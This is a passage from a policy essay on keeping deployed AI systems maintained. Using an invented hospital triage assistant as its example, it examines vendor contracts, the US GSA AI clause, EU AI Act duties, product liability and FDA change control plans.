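A model's weights don't wear out as roads do, so delay adds less to the price of many AI repairs. Changing the triage assistant's prompt to handle the new intake form costs about the same in October as in August. But in the meantime, the number of heart patients rated too low grows. Like the Zambian hauliers, they suffer from deferred maintenance in a way that doesn't appear in the budget of whoever put off the repair.

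"Pay now or pay more later" is a better argument for documentation and for removing shortcuts. An engineer needs ten minutes to record why she added the line about the word "chest", and her successor may need days to work it out. No study gives a multiplier for how much more work the delay causes, and the multipliers for roads don't apply.

The high returns on infrastructure also depend on how long it lasts. About half of Healy and Malhotra's $15 comes after the first four years, and most models in use today will be gone by then. Work that outlasts a model, such as a collection of old triage notes with known outcomes, is more like a levee in this respect than a repair to one model's prompt is.

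Public ownership makes less difference than it might seem, because a vendor's managers also choose between launches that people notice and upkeep that they don't. Vendors don't face voters, but their customers can leave. If customers can tell that the product has got worse, that is a stronger threat than losing 0.2 points per pothole. An AI system that fails silently is more like the levee than the pothole, so the disaster results are probably the better guide to how buyers will behave.

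The road funds suggest that setting money aside for upkeep helps only when the money is hard to divert to other uses. The problem with America's matching grants could also arise in AI, where investors may finance new models more readily than work on old ones. Both lessons are drawn from governments rather than companies, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

Paying a contractor to keep something in good condition is practical only if that condition is easy to measure. An inspector can drive a road with a roughness meter in an afternoon, and the contractor can't easily dispute the reading. To learn as much about the triage assistant, the hospital would have to reread hundreds of old cases and find out what happened to the patients.

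## Can contracts make vendors pay for upkeep?

The cost of rereading cases limits what a hospital can demand in a contract, but the hospital could still make the vendor pay for part of the harm that neglect causes. It could also require specific upkeep tasks, such as testing every new version, which are easier to check than the accuracy of urgency levels. The US government has begun requiring such tasks in a standard clause for the language models it buys.

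### How a contract moves the cost

In the earlier invented example, a vendor that bears a quarter of the harm from its faults spends $0.55 million a year on upkeep, although the best amount is $1.24 million. If a contract made the vendor pay for all the harm, it would choose to spend $1.24 million without anyone telling it how to do the work.

Few vendors would sign such a contract, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability to customers. A cap can remove the incentive for upkeep. Suppose the harm comes as a regular yearly bill and the vendor's liability is capped at $600,000. With no upkeep, the vendor pays $600,000. With the best upkeep, it pays $1.24 million for the work and $500,000 for the remaining harm, or $1.74 million in all. The vendor saves money by letting the product decay, as it would under any cap below $1.74 million. Real harm is less regular, so a capped vendor would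 still gain by preventing small faults whose cost stays under the cap.

Making the vendor pay for faults the hospital causes would also be a mistake. The hospital replaced its intake form in August without telling the vendor. If the vendor had to pay for the resulting errors, the hospital would have less reason to give a warning next time. A better contract would require the hospital to tell the vendor about changes to its forms, and the vendor to retest the assistant within a week of being told. Patients aren't party to the contract, so they depend on the hospital to bargain for them, except where the law gives them claims of their own.

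### What ordinary terms leave out

Contracts for hosted software typically promise a minimum uptime, the share of time the service responds. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the service fails for longer, the customer gets a service credit, a discount on a bill. The triage assistant answered within two seconds throughout the months when it rated heart patients too low, so the hospital would have received no credit under such a contract.

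Vendors have a fair reason to promise uptime but not accuracy. Both sides can measure uptime automatically, while accuracy depends on what each customer asks and on outcomes that perhaps only the customer knows. For example, a vendor with thousands of customers can't find out what happened to each hospital's patients.

The vendor may be unable to get better terms from the developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) describes the major model providers' terms as "standardized, non-negotiable". The coalition represents companies that sell to the US government and was asking for lighter duties on them, so it had reason to stress how little bargaining power they have. But if large federal contractors can't change a developer's terms, a small medical-software firm is unlikely to do better.

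### The American government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for many US agencies, is a much stronger buyer. It published a first draft of its AI clause in March 2026 and a revised draft in June, which received more than 75 comments. The final version, clause 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final version includes some of the changes industry groups had asked for.

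GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, which lets it apply the terms before formal rulemaking. Officials may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause covers purchases of language-model products, but not a contractor's internal use of AI. The table compares the terms that matter most for upkeep, and its March column is based on GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

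| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes | "Reasonable effort" to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Same periods, "reasonable efforts" | Same periods, "reasonable efforts" |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it |
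| Duty regarding other companies' models | Contractor answers for their compliance | "Due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" in vetting subcontractors |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor deals with the problem | Until the contractor deals with the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a failed system | No stated limit | A limit that each contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the affected order |

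The June terms on replacement models kept the same periods as the March version, although the law firm PilieroMazza described the June terms as "far less burdensome than the prior version". The terms were eased mainly by reducing the contractor's responsibility for models it doesn't control.

**Successor access.** The 30 or 15 days let an agency run the replacement while the old model still works. This makes testing possible and reduces the number of cases it needs. The hospital would need about 2,200 cases from each of two products to tell a 5% error rate from a 7% one. If it can run the same old notes through both versions, much of the chance variation between patient samples cancels out. Suppose only the old version is right on 3% of all notes, and only the new version is right on 1%. About 800 notes with known outcomes would then be enough, and software could run them in a day.

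The agency needs those notes before the period starts. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) advises private buyers to copy the clause's structure and argues that without a buyer's own tests the window is "just a countdown". Zava also recommends that the contract specify when the window begins and exactly how the buyer will access the new model.

A contractor must report a material change within seven days of identifying it if the change makes answers worse or less truthful, materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. Because the duty begins only when the contractor identifies a change, a contractor that never checks has nothing to report, and the burden falls most heavily on companies that monitor well.

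A duty to monitor would close this gap, and both drafts called for regular checks of the system's outputs against verified sources. But they excluded "Data Outputs", defined as the content a model generates under the contract, from these checks, so the contractor would have left out the answers that officials were using.

A government agency may run automated tests on the system its staff use, and the contractor must make "best efforts" to provide the tools. This wording is weaker than the March draft, which required contractors to provide them. Testing the live system is important because the prompt, filters or servers may be at fault even when the model is sound. In 2025, for example, a routing error at Anthropic affected customers' requests although Claude's weights had not changed.

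For systems that work in several steps, the clause also requires a summary of the actions, sources and choices of model that the system records. This summary would help an engineer find where an AI agent went wrong, although the clause states that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

When a third-party developer decides to retire a model it controls, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice. The contractor must then make best efforts to provide access to the replacement as soon as it becomes available. How much time this leaves before the model is retired depends on the developer.

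A contractor that took all five business days to pass on a developer's notice would have cut Anthropic's 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 54, and Google's 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 22. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, there was no notice to pass on. Many of the government's contractors, like the triage vendor, sell products built on another company's model, and the clause can't provide time for evaluation that the model's developer hasn't allowed.

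### Who should answer for the developer's model

Most of the industry's objections concerned contractors' dependence on developers. GSA's June draft required 30 days' notice before any planned material change, including a change of model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that a contractor often learns about a change only if the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to limit the duty to changes the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover.

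The data company Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes Palantir's comments, which called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's model. Palantir is right about faults that only retraining can fix. But a contractor chooses which model to sell, can test it every week and can often switch to another. An agency usually has less opportunity to do any of these, so it is reasonable to hold the contractor responsible for a poor choice even when the contractor can't repair the model.

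Nvidia, by contrast, objected to the June draft telling contractors to pass duties on to developers, because the developer of an open-weight model may have no dealings with the government and never see its data. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, also called this unworkable and asked for the clause to be phased in. The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is fairer to the developer, but when a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the clause gives the developer no new reason to maintain the model.

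GSA also gave the clause priority over a contractor's standard terms, including those that users accept by clicking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This settles conflicts between the contractor and the government, but it doesn't oblige a developer that has signed neither contract to give the contractor anything.

The coalition's most useful suggestion was that GSA negotiate directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those whose terms it accepts. The duties would then fall on the companies able to perform them, and small contractors wouldn't each have to seek the same promise. But agencies would have fewer models to choose from, and a small developer might struggle to get on the list.

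### Secret tests and vague promises

A contract for a triage assistant can't list every note a nurse might type or specify the right answer to each, the way a contract to build a wall can describe the wall. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Its effect in unforeseen cases depends on which party gets to decide and how a court would read its general wording.

A "reasonable efforts" clause is one way to fill the gap. It protects a contractor from being penalized for something outside its control, but the contractor may be able to satisfy it just by asking the developer for early access and keeping a record of the refusal. A more precise clause would list the minimum steps, such as requesting access within two days, offering a substitute model and reporting any refusal to the buyer.

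Contracts can also require upkeep through tests the buyer chooses. Keeping the tests secret prevents a contractor from tuning its product to the questions, but also leaves it unsure what to maintain. Writing for small technology firms, ACT complained in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that under the June draft a contractor might not see the government's methods until it faced termination. PilieroMazza read the same draft as requiring the government to disclose enough for the contractor to fix the problem. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. ACT objected that the draft set no minimum time for repairs.

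ACT proposed that the government describe its tests in general terms when it signs the contract and not change that description later. This seems the right compromise. The hospital could promise to test the system on notes about chest pain, feverish children and patients who speak little English, and still keep the notes secret.

ACT also warned that companies would charge more to cover the risk of sudden termination. Somebody has to fund monitoring and repairs, so a higher price is acceptable if it pays for them, but it is wasteful if it covers only the risk that an official will interpret a vague word differently from the contractor.

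The civil-society groups were mainly worried about vague political language. Both drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", and the final clause drops most of this wording. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected that the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause doesn't define. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many changes but still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market.

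The government's right to suspend use at any time avoids much of the difficulty, because an official doesn't have to prove that quality has fallen below a standard. The right gives real bargaining power to an agency that can easily work without the model, but one that has moved its staff and records onto the system may not dare to suspend it. The drafts required contractors to let agencies export their data in standard formats, which would make the threat to leave more believable.

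### When protecting data makes repair harder

Some data rules in the same contract can hinder upkeep. Both drafts barred contractors from using the government's feedback to improve a system if that feedback contained government data or confidential information. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that a contractor might learn of a defect this way and then be unable to use that knowledge to fix its commercial product. Both drafts also placed limits on contractor staff reading government data, which could slow repairs much as privacy rules hampered Anthropic's engineers in 2025.

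The government has good reason for these limits, because prompts can reveal what an agency is working on. The final clause allows support and maintenance providers to use government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A hospital could be more specific by agreeing in advance with the vendor on how to handle faults. The hospital would remove identifying details from the failed notes, and the vendor could then use the notes for repairs and tests but not for advertising or unrelated products.

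When a contract ends, the clause normally requires the contractor to delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights and backups, and to document the deletion. An agency should therefore export its test cases and change records first, or it will have to start again with the next supplier.

### What a hospital can ask for

A single hospital can't expect a vendor to sign GSA's clause unchanged, but it can ask for terms that add little work for a vendor that already maintains its product properly. For example, the vendor could keep a dated record of every change to the prompt, filters and model, forward the developer's retirement notices on the day they arrive, and let the hospital run its own test notes through the live assistant.

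Zava recommends trying out such rights during the pilot, before the hospital signs the contract. The hospital would ask the vendor to run a test on the real system and retrieve the record of one answer. If the vendor can't do this while it is trying to win the sale, it probably won't do it in the second year.

This also makes compliance easier to verify. The hospital needs months to find out whether the error rate has risen from 5% to 7%, but it can find out in an afternoon whether the vendor reran 800 old notes before its last update. A vendor may still run the tests and ignore the results, so the contract should also specify which results block an update.

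Larger groups could get stronger terms. Twenty hospitals that buy together can share a lawyer and a set of test notes, and a vendor that rejects their terms loses twenty customers instead of one. Even a group that size may be too small to influence the developer of the vendor's model, but it could pay the vendor to keep a second developer's model tested and ready.

### Pricing the whole life of a system

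A buyer that compares only subscription prices will tend to pick a vendor that leaves upkeep to its customers. Suppose the assistant costs $60,000 a year and the hospital expects to use it for five years. Its doctors reread 100 cases a month, at 15 minutes each and $150 an hour. If models last about 14 months, the model will change four times in those five years.

| Cost over five years | Vendor that supports testing | Cheaper vendor |
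|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Monthly case reviews | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Four changes of model | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Closing the system and keeping its records | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $580,000 | $590,000 |

The second vendor charges $10,000 a year less, but it keeps no record of changes and gives no early access to new versions. Each change of model therefore costs the hospital $25,000 in testing and approval, compared with $10,000 under the first vendor. Overall, the hospital loses $10,000 by choosing the second vendor instead of saving $50,000. It will spend $280,000 on upkeep and closure with the first vendor, nearly as much as the subscription, and $340,000 with the second, well above the subscription. If the hospital approves only the subscription in the first year, it will have to weigh the case reviews against new purchases every year after that,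 and the reviews are easy to cancel.

It is best for the hospital to ask for these prices before signing, while it can still choose another vendor. Once nurses rely on the assistant and other software uses its urgency levels, the vendor can charge more for the same work. But the vendor can't know what the model's developer will charge in four years or how many models the developer will retire. A fixed five-year total would need a large safety margin, or it could bankrupt an unlucky vendor. It makes more sense to fix the price of each task, such as switching to a new model, and let the number of tasks vary.

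### Four ways to pay

Payment designs differ mainly in who loses money when something goes wrong.

| Design | What the vendor risks | What the buyer still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by measured performance | Lower pay for bad results, including results due to chance | Faults that the measure misses |
| Service credits | A small discount after an outage | Nearly all the harm from wrong answers |
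| Holdback | Part of its fee if it skips agreed work | Work done on time that doesn't prevent harm |
| Separately priced support | Extra costs, if the price is fixed | Paying for support it may not need, and all the harm that remains |

Payment by measured performance comes closest to making the vendor bear the harm, but small samples make it unreliable. Suppose the hospital rereads 100 cases a month and cuts the fee whenever more than seven patients were rated too low. A vendor whose true error rate is 5% would be penalized by chance in about 13% of months. The new form raised the overall rate only to 5.75%, which would increase the chance of a penalty to about 22%, so most penalties would still be due to luck.

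If the hospital reviewed 100 heart cases separately, the same rule would almost certainly catch the fault. But the vendor would then have reason to concentrate on heart patients and neglect others. It could also avoid penalties by rating everybody as urgent, so the contract would have to penalise over-triage as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem for employees.

Service credits are easy to administer and work well for faults whose duration a computer can measure. Even if a contract extended them to wrong answers, the amounts would usually be too small to matter. A 10% credit on the assistant's $5,000 monthly fee is $500, while a proper review of the heart cases would take an engineer two weeks.

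With a holdback, the buyer keeps part of the price until the vendor has finished specified work. The hospital might keep $9,000 of the year's $60,000 and release it once the vendor has supplied its change record, run the agreed tests before each update and repaired any dangerous failures they found. If the vendor doesn't do the work, the hospital can keep the $9,000 without having to sue. But a small vendor may find it hard to wait a year for 15% of its fee, and the hospital could find excuses not to pay. Quarterly releases and an outside reviewer would reduce both problems.

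Separately priced support does the least to penalize vendors for bad results, but it gives upkeep its own budget. It works best for tasks whose timing the buyer can predict, such as preparing for a retirement date. It also suits vendors that can't afford to insure the hospital against serious harm, which includes most small vendors. However, a hospital short of money can easily cut a separate item from its budget.

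The most practical contract for the triage assistant would combine fixed-price support with a holdback that depends on tests and repairs. Penalties for measured errors could come later, if enough hospitals pool their reviews to distinguish a vendor's poor performance from bad luck.

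## Can the law require upkeep?

A law can control the developer and give the hospital's patients a claim against the vendor. The hospital can't do either by contract, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. The table compares the five sets of rules in the European Union and the United States that are directly relevant to upkeep, as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | What a producer has to do | For how long | Penalty | Dates |
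|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor the system, correct it, report serious incidents and keep records | The system's lifetime; ten years for technical documents | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Fix security flaws and supply free updates | At least five years, unless the product's expected use is shorter | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
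| EU Product Liability Directive | Pay for injuries and certain other losses that a defective product causes | Usually ten years | Compensation, with no fixed limit | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Test each pre-approved change in the agreed way | While the maker updates the device under the plan | Action by the regulator if the maker departs from the plan | Final guidance issued in August 2025 |
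| US guidance on banks' models | Test models independently and monitor them (advice only) | While the bank uses the model | None for ignoring the guidance alone | Revised on 17 April 2026 |

### Monitoring under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's upkeep duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for emergency patient triage, so the Act would cover the invented assistant if the hospital were in Europe. The main duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, which here is the vendor.

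*Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. A vendor that obeyed this rule couldn't wait for somebody to complain. It would already have been gathering evidence, such as nurses' overrides and later diagnoses, when the hospital changed its intake form in August. But the monitoring only has to be in proportion to the risk, and the rule doesn't set how many cases the vendor must reread or how often.

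*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) sets out other articles on repair and documentation. A system's instructions must state its expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs and how often. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must keep technical documents for ten years after launch, but logs for only six months unless the system's purpose calls for longer. Six months would have been enough to investigate the intake form, since a doctor noticed the pattern within two months. Some of the faults that Sambasivan and colleagues heard about took two or three years to show up, so six months of logs would be too short to investigate those.

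The hospital would also have to monitor the assistant according to the vendor's instructions, and stop using it and alert the authorities if it seemed dangerous. A deployer that controls a system's inputs must also make sure they are relevant and representative, which would make the hospital partly responsible for the new form.

Much of this work depends on the developer. The Act requires a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A July 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule, so a small vendor now has an argument against a developer that offers only its standard terms. But the rule doesn't set a minimum notice period for retiring a model. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models. The Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components from the written agreement, but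 not suppliers of general-purpose models, who may not know which vendors have downloaded their weights.

Suppose the assistant rates a heart patient as able to wait, and the patient goes home and dies. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report a death within ten days of learning of the incident. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents, and two days for widespread violations of people's rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the assistant counted as a medical device, the provider would instead report the death under the law on devices. The provider must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule affects upkeep because a hurried change to the prompt could make the fault impossible to reproduce.

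These deadlines don't help if the hospital never connects the death with the assistant. Incident reporting works well for crashes and outages, but reporting silent failures depends almost entirely on monitoring.

### Dates and fines

The vendor doesn't have to do most of this yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that took effect in July, postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

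The articles on post-market monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the articles will probably have little effect until those rules apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template. National enforcement will also have to wait in member states that have not set up their supervisory authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

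Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines may be rare, because the Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice".

Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The EU's code of practice commits them to monitoring after release and to tracking incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the reporting deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The code mainly covers large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, so a developer could follow it carefully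 and still not notice that its model had become worse at judging chest pain.

The Act's fines may be too small to change what a small vendor does. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A vendor with sales of €10 million a year can therefore be fined at most €300,000.

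In the earlier example, a vendor that bears a quarter of the harm spends about $690,000 a year too little on upkeep. Spending that much more would save it about $375,000 in refunds and lost customers, leaving it roughly $318,000 a year worse off. If a euro is worth a dollar, the maximum fine is slightly less than that loss, even if an inspector imposed it every year. An order to withdraw the product is a much stronger threat, because the vendor would lose all its sales.

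The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies it supervises directly, up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover, until they comply. Daily penalties work better against deferred maintenance than a single fine, since each day of delay costs the company more.

### Security updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to simply ordering companies to maintain their software. It requires makers of most products that contain software and connect to a device or network to deal with security flaws throughout a "support period". According to *Support period*, on the compliance site eucybersecurity.org, this period must last at least five years unless the product's useful life is shorter, and the end date must be shown to buyers at the time of purchase.

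Makers must supply security repairs free of charge and ship them separately from new features, according to the same site's *Provide security updates throughout the support period*. Separate repairs are useful because updates to AI systems often break things that used to work. A hospital might reasonably insist on testing a new model before accepting it, but it should be able to install a security repair the same day.

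Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Its support duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The Act would do little for the heart patients because it deals with security, and a secure assistant can still misread "chest discomfort". It also leaves out most medical devices, which have their own rules, and hosted services that aren't part of a product. It would be more useful to a hospital that bought a program for running an open-weight model on its own computers, because the seller would have to keep that program secure for years after the sale.

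### How liability changes the vendor's decision

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024) makes some failures to maintain a product expensive, though it doesn't require upkeep. It treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

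A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence would help the triage vendor, whose assistant worked properly until August. But the directive removes the defence when the defect comes from a missing update that was necessary for safety and the product is still under the maker's control. A hosted assistant is under the vendor's control until the vendor switches it off. A court might still decide that a new prompt was not a necessary update, or put some of the blame on the hospital.

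The size of the incentive depends on how much of the harm the vendor pays for. In the earlier example, the harm is 6e^(−2m) million dollars a year when the vendor spends m million on upkeep. If the vendor bears a share s of that harm, its next dollar of upkeep saves it 12s·e^(−2m) dollars. It stops spending when that saving falls to one dollar, at m = ½ ln(12s). Suppose the vendor already bears a quarter of the harm through refunds and lost customers, and injured people then recover some fraction of the other three-quarters.

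| Fraction of other people's losses that the vendor must pay | Its share of all the harm | Upkeep it chooses ($m) | Harm that remains ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.55 | 2.00 | 2.55 |
| A tenth | 32.5% | 0.68 | 1.54 | 2.22 |
| A third | 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| All | 100% | 1.24 | 0.50 | 1.74 |

Partial liability can still be useful. On these invented numbers, making the vendor pay for a third of other people's losses achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement. The table leaves out legal fees, which can be large, and assumes that the vendor can pay. A small firm that would go bankrupt after one serious claim has little more to fear from a second, unless it has an insurer that requires proper monitoring.

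Getting even a tenth may be difficult when a system fails silently. A man who has a heart attack two days after leaving hospital is unlikely to blame a triage program he never saw. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the hospital to tell patients that it uses such a system. The directive allows courts to order the vendor to disclose evidence, and to presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

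These disclosure rules could discourage monitoring, because a company that records its faults creates evidence against itself. But a vendor with no records would also be in a weak position, especially once the AI Act requires it to keep them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, advises companies to document their support periods, responses to security flaws and decisions to end support. Its advice to check which supplier is responsible for safety updates could also help settle who maintains the triage model.

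The directive protects only individuals, and only against certain losses, chiefly injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of data. A person who misses out on a job because a screening model has drifted would have to rely on other laws. The hospital would too if the assistant's errors cost it money.

The new regime applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. Many older summaries give 9 December, but the EU has corrected the text (Baird 2026, Drug & Device Law blog). Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Reed Smith counted 12 more with draft laws and five with no known public progress. If a country is late, an injured patient generally can't use the directive to sue a private company, so the older national law still matters.

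Liability can also affect companies other than the one that made the mistake. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a surge in the legal risk facing American suppliers of the polymers used in medical implants. Patenting of implants fell sharply compared with other medical technologies, while patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position to those suppliers. If medical customers bring it little revenue and a serious risk of lawsuits, it may forbid medical use, and the triage vendor would lose its model.

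### Approving repairs in advance

In the United States, medical device makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most devices that carry significant risk. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that they generally need permission again for significant changes, unless the FDA has already agreed to a plan for them. This is a problem for AI because a model may need several changes a year.

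A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and what could go wrong. The maker can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

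Suppose the triage assistant were an approved device. Its plan might let the vendor revise the prompt whenever a hospital changed its intake form, provided the vendor first reran 800 old notes and the assistant rated no more than 6% of heart patients too low. With the August form, the assistant rates about 1.5 more heart patients too low each day. If a new application took six months, that would add up to about 270 patients while the vendor waited. If the vendor could test and release the change in two weeks, it would be about 21.

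These plans make upkeep cheaper and quicker, but a maker with an approved plan can still choose to do nothing. They also work only for changes the maker can describe in advance. The vendor can plan for new forms, but it would struggle to specify tests for a replacement model the developer hasn't built.

Other FDA rules require makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency's records give some idea of how well this works for AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues compared 950 AI devices with the FDA's list of recalls. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls often correct a device rather than remove it from use, so makers do repair some faults after launch. The early recalls also suggest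 that better testing beforehand could have caught some faults.

Few recalls can mean either few faults or poor monitoring, and the reports of harm point towards the latter. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, examined reports about AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. They concluded that the FDA's reporting system, designed with more conventional devices in mind, can't properly assess the safety of AI. A wrong classification can be harder to spot than a broken pump because it may look like an ordinary medical misjudgement. Neither study compares devices under these rules with similar devices free of them, so they can't establish how much upkeep the rules cause.

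### Banks and their models

American banks have had official guidance on looking after their models since 2011, long before most companies used AI. Regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the builders test each one, and continue checking the models in use. Three regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

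The new guidance is weaker than the version it replaced. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as confirming that the guidance contains no "enforceable standards" and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that regulators can still criticize a bank if its weak management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that it also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, although the regulators plan to ask for information about them. The guidance therefore covers a bank's older credit-scoring model but not a generative AI chatbot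 that discusses the loan with a customer.

The 2011 guidance may be why large banks employ teams to validate models, but banks also have their own reasons to avoid losing money through bad models, and they don't generally publish what they spend on validation. If they start to cut these teams after the revision, official pressure was probably part of the reason they funded the work.

Even a bank with a validation team can neglect a model. In January 2012, nine months after regulators issued the original guidance, JPMorgan adopted a new model for estimating how much one of its trading offices could lose on a bad day. The bank's reviewers had approved it, although staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. The estimate fell by about half. JPMorgan reported in 2013 that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The office lost more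 than $6 billion in 2012. The loss came mostly from its trades, but the faulty estimate helped hide the danger.

### When rules discourage repairs

If every change requires approval, companies have reason to leave faults alone. The AI Act could have this effect even before its high-risk duties begin. A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its maker significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that sold the triage assistant to private hospitals before December 2027 could fix small faults freely, but a thorough redesign would subject the assistant to all the duties, so the vendor might keep adding lines of code like the one about the word "chest" instead.

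The exemption may not last long for products built on rented models. Developers typically retire a model within a year or two, and if replacing it counts as a significant change, the vendor will then lose its exemption. The law would start to apply while the vendor was busy with the migration.

Once the duties apply, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For most uses on the Act's list, including triage, the provider carries out the assessment itself, which makes the requirement easier to meet. Changes that the provider planned in the original assessment don't count as substantial, and the FDA has a similar arrangement. For urgent, unplanned faults, regulators could allow a company to make the repair at once and submit its tests afterwards. That carries some risk of a bad patch, but delaying the repair until the paperwork is done would let the fault keep hurting people.

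### Paperwork in place of monitoring

A regulator can check in an hour whether a company has a monitoring plan, but finding out whether the plan catches faults takes much longer. Companies will concentrate on what the regulator checks. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, Gauci (2026) sees a gap between what the AI Act demands and what engineers can do, since NIST's report on monitoring found no validated methods or agreed measures for AI systems in use. A vendor could therefore spend its whole upkeep budget on writing a monitoring plan without having a validated way to carry it out.

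This objection is a good reason to keep the required documents short, but engineers know how to do more than it implies. The hospital can reread old cases and compare urgency levels with diagnoses without waiting for a new standard. Regulators could ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as the last ten faults the vendor found, how it found them and how many days each repair took. They should look more closely at a vendor that reports no faults in a year of real use than at one that reports ten.

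### The burden on small firms

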